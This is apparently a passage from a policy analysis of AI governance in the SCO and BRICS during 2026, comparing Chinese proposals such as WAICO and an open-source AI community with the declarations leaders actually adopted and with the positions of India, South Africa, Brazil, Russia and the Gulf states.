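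This argument has some merit, because a foreign power can now fake a minister's voice cheaply, and a small state with few specialists will struggle to expose the forgery in time. But the argument covers only attacks from abroad, while the rules would apply to everyone. In the same July statement, the ministers called "attempts to discredit the government agencies" of members unacceptable. That wording covers both a foreign intelligence service that circulates a fake video of the police and a local journalist who proves that the police take bribes. The ministers proposed no court or independent body that could distinguish between the two.

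It is less certain how much the SCO itself would add to such control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no member, observer or dialogue partner has received real support from the organisation on a security issue that the state could call existential, and cites Russia's failure to unite the SCO behind its war in Ukraine. Governments that censor the internet already do so under their own laws, so a joint declaration mainly gives them a text to cite when others object. This could change if a new information security centre, which will be part of the SCO's planned Universal Centre for security threats in Tashkent, starts to share tools or lists of banned material. The leaders approved the Universal Centre's rules in Bishkek but were still hoping it would begin real work soon.

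### Offers by single members

Several leaders also made their own proposals at the summit. Each came from a single country, and the others have not adopted it. News reports often do not distinguish these proposals from the 28 documents.

| Country | Offer | What is known of sites and dates |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI application cooperation centre; 100 technology cooperation projects | Centre had a director by June 2026; projects over three years |
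| Kazakhstan | Network of AI centres; digital platform for tracking cargo | First meeting of AI experts in Astana |
| Uzbekistan | Open Multilingual Data Corpus | AI forum in Tashkent in 2027 |
| Tajikistan | Digital platform for farming and the environment | No details |
| Kyrgyzstan | Common technological space with equal access for members | No details |
| Pakistan | Sovereign AI infrastructure and a governance framework | Pakistan chairs until the 2027 summit |

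China's centre is the furthest along. Chinese officials proposed it at a forum in Tianjin in 2025 to train people, build industrial partnerships and offer open-source services (CADE's *SCO members invited to join new AI cooperation plan*). Xi took up the idea at the summit that September. By June 2026 a China-SCO centre for AI cooperation had a director, Pan Jingyu, who visited the SCO's secretary-general in Beijing. This is probably the centre that China announced in Bishkek, under a slightly different name. According to the SCO (2026), the secretary-general praised "the decision of the Chinese side" and offered to coordinate. On this account, the centre is a Chinese institution with SCO contacts, much like the Shanghai centre that China set up for BRICS.

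Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed a network that would connect leading universities, research institutes and technology companies (Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Tokayev proposes SCO network of AI centers with universities, tech firms* (2026)). His prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, proposed it again in October at the SCO heads of government meeting in Dushanbe. According to RAPSI's *Казахстан предложил создать сеть центров ИИ в рамках ШОС* (2026), Bektenov also wanted the meeting of AI experts in Astana to become a regular event with a higher status. This repetition of the network proposal suggests that the leaders had not agreed to it in Bishkek.

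Uzbekistan's proposed data corpus would add to the text available for training language models in Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Tajik. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and models tend to work less well in these languages because far less text is online than in English or Chinese. The corpus would be shared and open, so it would help any developer, including Chinese and American ones. Mirziyoyev (2026), in *Address by the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan Shavkat Mirziyoyev*, asked the other leaders for a formal decision to create it, but did not say who would supply the texts or pay for the work. In the same speech he suggested that the SCO become an early partner of WAICO, China's new AI organisation.

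No leader appears to have named a sum of money for any of these offers. One possible source of funding is the SCO Development Bank, which interested members decided in Tianjin to establish. A year later, the leaders reported only "active progress" on founding it. Mirziyoyev urged them to open the bank and start choosing projects for it, with digital infrastructure among the priorities.

Pakistan now chairs the SCO and will host the 2027 summit, which gives it the best chance to advance its proposed framework for AI governance. Its theme includes "Turning Vision into Action", and it has named AI among its priorities. The framework would still need the consent of every member, including India, unless Pakistan settles for another statement that India does not join.

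## How far other members follow China

India chaired the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, so a government that competes with China for influence among developing countries led the drafting. Xi Jinping came with several offers on AI. Comparing his speeches with the leaders' New Delhi Declaration gives a good idea of how much of a Chinese plan the other members will endorse.

### Xi's offers and the leaders' text

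On Saturday Xi urged BRICS countries to encourage open-source development and welcomed them to join WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). He was more specific on Sunday, listing AI first among five initiatives (*Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, 2026). China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community", support joint work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and hold seminars and training courses. The other initiatives included a cloud platform for digital industry, help building smart factories and an alliance for training engineers.

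The wording of the main offer differs slightly between languages. In Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech, the "community" is a 专区, which is closer to a dedicated zone or section, and Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translated it that way. A community suggests that members contribute to it and help run it, whereas a zone could be a page on a Chinese website from which others download Chinese models. Xi did not specify a host, licence terms, budget or starting date that would show which he meant.

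The leaders' declaration is much more reserved. The table draws on two sources. *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026) is People's Daily's abridged Chinese version of the declaration, and *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.* is a summary by BISEP, a BRICS information platform, of a Japan Times report.

| What China proposed | What the leaders adopted |
|---|---|
| Open-source AI community or zone | No explicit endorsement |
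| Membership of WAICO | No explicit endorsement; credit for China's AI conference in Shanghai |
| Cloud platform for digital industry | They note China's suggestion of a digital cooperation network with an information portal |
| Using AI to modernise industry | Praise for a BRICS industrial centre, set up with a UN agency, that holds exchanges on AI |
| Smart factories and shared standards | Praise for the existing working group on intelligent manufacturing and robotics |

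The leaders praised what already existed but only noted the new Chinese proposal. They wrote that AI offers immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development, and that using it well is vital to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South (developing and emerging countries). BISEP reports that they also called for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe and reliable. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, is very unlikely to have cut an endorsement of WAICO from its version.

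The missing endorsements aren't all equally informative. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that the leaders adopted the text on Saturday, a day before Xi presented his five initiatives. Negotiators may have known about the initiatives in advance, but they had little time to agree on an open-source community if China raised it late. By contrast, China had been promoting WAICO for more than a year, so its absence is better evidence that at least one member didn't want it in the text, or that China didn't think it worth pressing for.

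The drafting history supports the same conclusion. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, and The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) gives their main points on AI: major opportunities for growth and sustainable development, and cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. The leaders used very similar language in September. The May document, which was only a chair's statement, credited both India's AI summit and the Shanghai conference, which looks like an ordinary diplomatic trade between two hosts. The abridged declaration in a Chinese newspaper credits only Shanghai. The full text may well credit India's summit too, since a Chinese newspaper short of space had an obvious reason to keep the sentence about Shanghai and drop the one about India.

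Another passage shows how China can make agreement look closer than it is. In the English text that El Ciudadano printed, the leaders aim "to build a brighter shared future for the international community". People's Daily gives the same aim as building a "community with a shared future for humanity", Xi's best-known foreign policy slogan, so a Chinese reader could conclude that India had adopted it.

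### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and China offered to host its headquarters there. The government said WAICO would match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, help developing countries build capacity, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. According to BISEP, it had nearly 30 member countries by the New Delhi summit.

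That is more countries than BRICS has members, but the total doesn't show which BRICS or SCO states are included. Xi's invitation implies that some BRICS members had yet to join. Two weeks earlier, Uzbekistan's president, speaking only for his own government, had suggested that the SCO as a whole become an early partner of WAICO.

WAICO also partly conflicts with a statement China had just signed. Li proposed the organisation less than three weeks after BRICS leaders warned in Rio that duplication of AI governance efforts "must be avoided at all costs". Training and matchmaking are consistent with that warning, because poorer countries need far more of both than the UN can pay for, and a second provider does no harm. A role in setting rules and standards is harder to defend. Every UN member has a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the UN's telecommunications agency already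 writes technical standards. If some 30 governments settled their own rules elsewhere, they would create the kind of fragmentation the Rio statement was meant to prevent.

China answers that the UN remains the main channel and that WAICO adds to it. In New Delhi, Xi asked developing countries to uphold "the authority and role of the United Nations" and to work faster towards a global framework for AI based on consensus. He can also cite the Rio statement, which gives regional and other frameworks "complementary roles". This answer is reasonable as long as WAICO sticks to projects. It would be much weaker if WAICO's members agreed on standards first and then presented them to the UN as the view of the developing world. The same complaint applies to the G7's AI process, which is why China dislikes it.

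### India's own summit

India can gain a hearing on AI without a Chinese organisation. From 16 to 20 February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley in Britain in 2023. Indian officials counted more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers, according to Jiang.

Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The National (2026) lists the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates among them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives a later count of more than 90 countries and organisations. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), participants say that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They call for governments, companies and civil society to cooperate in seven areas,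 including wider access to AI resources, trustworthy systems and AI for science. They also promise to respect national sovereignty.

Much of the summit's declaration could have come from a Chinese draft, yet the United States endorsed it. Such broad agreement usually comes at the expense of firm commitments, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out that the declaration contains no concrete ones, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity.

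India also dealt directly with the leading American developers, which China's proposals in BRICS do not attempt. Jiang reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic joined Indian companies in a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effect on jobs, and to test their models better in under-represented languages, including India's 22 officially listed ones. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the state would add 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI, to the 38,000 it already offers to start-ups, researchers and students.

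Prime Minister Narendra Modi's argument overlaps with Xi's. He criticised countries and companies that develop AI behind closed doors as a strategic asset, and wanted it shared as a "global public good". But at the BRICS summit he warned against using technology and minerals as weapons, according to BISEP's *AI Cooperation*, a summary of an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Hindu. The warning about technology fits American chip controls, while the one about minerals fits China, which had restricted exports of rare earths the year before. The Hindu's editors say India is taking a middle path by not joining protests against American-led models while arguing that national rivalries should not decide how AI develops.

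### South Africa's proposal

South Africa made the most substantial safety proposal at the summit. President Cyril Ramaphosa wanted BRICS to set up "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", as quoted in Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). His conditions were meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as capabilities increase, and investment in developing countries' own AI.

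His reasons went well beyond the usual BRICS concerns about access. He said developers themselves were warning of systems that could carry out advanced cyber operations, help make biological weapons, act autonomously and eventually become hard for people to control. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), South Africa agrees with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, that AI companies need external checks, audits and government oversight. BRICS leaders had discussed artificial general intelligence in Rio a year earlier without mentioning loss of control.

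Ramaphosa's proposal to evaluate AI models is a better starting point than anything in the joint texts, because governments cannot regulate a dangerous capability that nobody has measured. The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises existing research but does not test models, so the proposal would overlap with the UN's work less than it first appears to. However, Ramaphosa did not say who would appoint the evaluators, whether they could examine a model before its release, or what would happen if a company refused. Chinese laboratories would have the most to submit, because they have the strongest models in BRICS. A duty to report serious incidents would be easier to agree on, since a government can impose it at home without opening its companies to foreign inspectors.

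South Africa's plan could also conflict with China's. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models would therefore mean keeping some models closed, or at least delaying their release. China may be moving in this direction too, as BISEP mentions official commentary suggesting that it should restrict access to its models' most powerful features. If it does, the open-source community will have to use weaker models.

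Ramaphosa made his proposal on Sunday, after the leaders had adopted their declaration. The proposal is South Africa's position and has no more standing in BRICS than Xi's initiatives do.

### Brazil, Russia and the Gulf

Brazil's position has been consistent since its year as chair. D'Auria, writing for the BRICS Brasil website, quoted the case made at the 2025 summit for "a governance model that is fair, inclusive, and equitable". Jiang finds that Brazil prefers to work through UN bodies. Brazil also signs memoranda with European and American technology companies.

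China's open-source offer nevertheless appeals to Brazil. Luca Belli, who directs a technology centre at the law school FGV Direito Rio, argues that Brazil should help shape the initiative, according to BISEP's *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*, a summary of an article on the Brazilian site Canaltech. According to the article, the value of open models to Brazilian users depends on what the developers share and on what terms. A company can adapt a model with the weights alone, but nobody can fully reproduce it or inspect how it was made without the training data and code. Brazil would also need computing power, data and skilled people. Its national AI plan for 2024–2028 envisages about 23 billion reais for these needs and for models in Portuguese.

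Russia wants to write AI rules as well as sign them, and it proposed its own AI ethics guidelines at the Kazan summit in 2024. Since 2022, sanctions have cut off most of its access to advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and it has put billions of roubles into domestic chips and public cloud platforms. Jiang describes BRICS as partly a way for Russia to get round Western restrictions. Russia therefore has a stronger motive than most members to support China's complaints about technology controls, but it presents itself as a model for others and is reluctant to accept a junior role.

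The Gulf states are the clearest example of countries keeping their options open with both China and the United States. Jiang counts the UAE and Saudi Arabia as full BRICS members, although Saudi Arabia's status is disputed, and reports that both have signed bilateral AI agreements with the United States. Under these agreements, they get advanced technology and accept strict security standards and scrutiny of their trade.

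The UAE has already had to choose once between American and Chinese technology. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati AI company G42, and the Biden administration required G42 to give up equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said of emerging technology, "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". A Microsoft executive later suggested that the UAE would find it increasingly difficult to return to Huawei, because moving between cloud systems is expensive.

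Chinese open models are easier for the UAE to accept than Chinese hardware, since a company can download the models and run them on American chips. An open-source community might therefore attract the UAE even if a shared BRICS computing network could not.

### A shared programme or useful common wording

Chinese experts tend to describe BRICS members as partners in a single programme. In China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology calls the group a "collective spokesperson" for the Global South on AI governance. Jiang Tianjiao, who led the Fudan report, adds that members have complementary strengths: China has open models and a complete industry, Russia and India have talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have many places to use AI.

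There is evidence for this reading. All members accepted the Rio statement, which contains several of China's main requests. In July 2026 they signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standardisation, which China Daily presents as their first joint move into international AI standards. The common language also keeps spreading. In late October, members of BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov's legal study also supports the idea of a shared programme, as it found that members align their principles so they can act together elsewhere.

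The Bengaluru agreement offers limited support for the idea that China leads BRICS on AI. Members signed it in India, under an Indian chair, and almost any developing country would ask for equal access to AI without Chinese prompting. China Daily's other main evidence is the China-BRICS centre, whose staff report 55 matchmaking events for companies and training for 105 senior officials in 58 countries. That is fewer than two officials per country on average, and most of the 58 countries are neither members nor partners of BRICS.

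The other reading is that members take Chinese technology and sign common wording while they keep their other partners. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the same Fudan report, since a Shanghai university has no obvious reason to exaggerate divisions among the members. Jiang sorts the members by their dependence on Western technology. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE rely on it heavily and try to limit the risk. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt look for alternatives through several partners, and Egypt invests with Chinese companies in AI parks. Only Russia and Iran have been forced to do without most Western technology. The report treats these differences as obstacles to buying equipment together, sharing computing power and developing alternatives to Western systems. It also says India remains wary of dominant technological powers "from either East or West".

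Members also differ on what they want sovereignty over. Brazil and India pay most attention to data and its movement across borders, Russia to domestic chips and models, and South Africa to citizens' access and participation. They can all endorse digital sovereignty in a joint statement while passing quite different laws.

Only about 55% of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, and roughly a quarter use the internet. A free language model is of limited help there until the country has more power lines and data centres, and the leaders who met in New Delhi did not assign anyone to build them.

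The second reading better explains the behaviour of most members. It accounts for the UAE's American agreements, India's dealings with American companies and Brazil's interest in Chinese models on negotiated terms, which the first reading does not easily explain. Russia and Iran are closer to the first reading, though mainly because they have fewer choices. Even so, ten governments repeating the same claims about access and sovereignty at the UN will make those claims harder to ignore, whether or not they think of China as their leader. After the summit, Ramaphosa told reporters that members wanted a system with "no dominance of one player or country over others" (SAnews, *BRICS Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). He was presumably thinking mostly of the United States, but the principle would also limit how far South Africa follows China.

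### China's turn in 2027

According to BISEP, China is expected to return to AI governance when it chairs and hosts the 19th BRICS summit in 2027. Chinese state media have suggested a focus on AI, the digital economy and green development. Xi has announced a BRICS forum on trade in services for the same year.

The chair has the right to create working bodies, so China can then give the open-source community a formal place in the group even if the leaders say little about it. The community was still a proposal when Canaltech discussed it in November 2026. China can start building it alone, and members who want the models can use them. An endorsement of WAICO in the leaders' declaration would be much harder to get, because India and the UAE would both have to agree.
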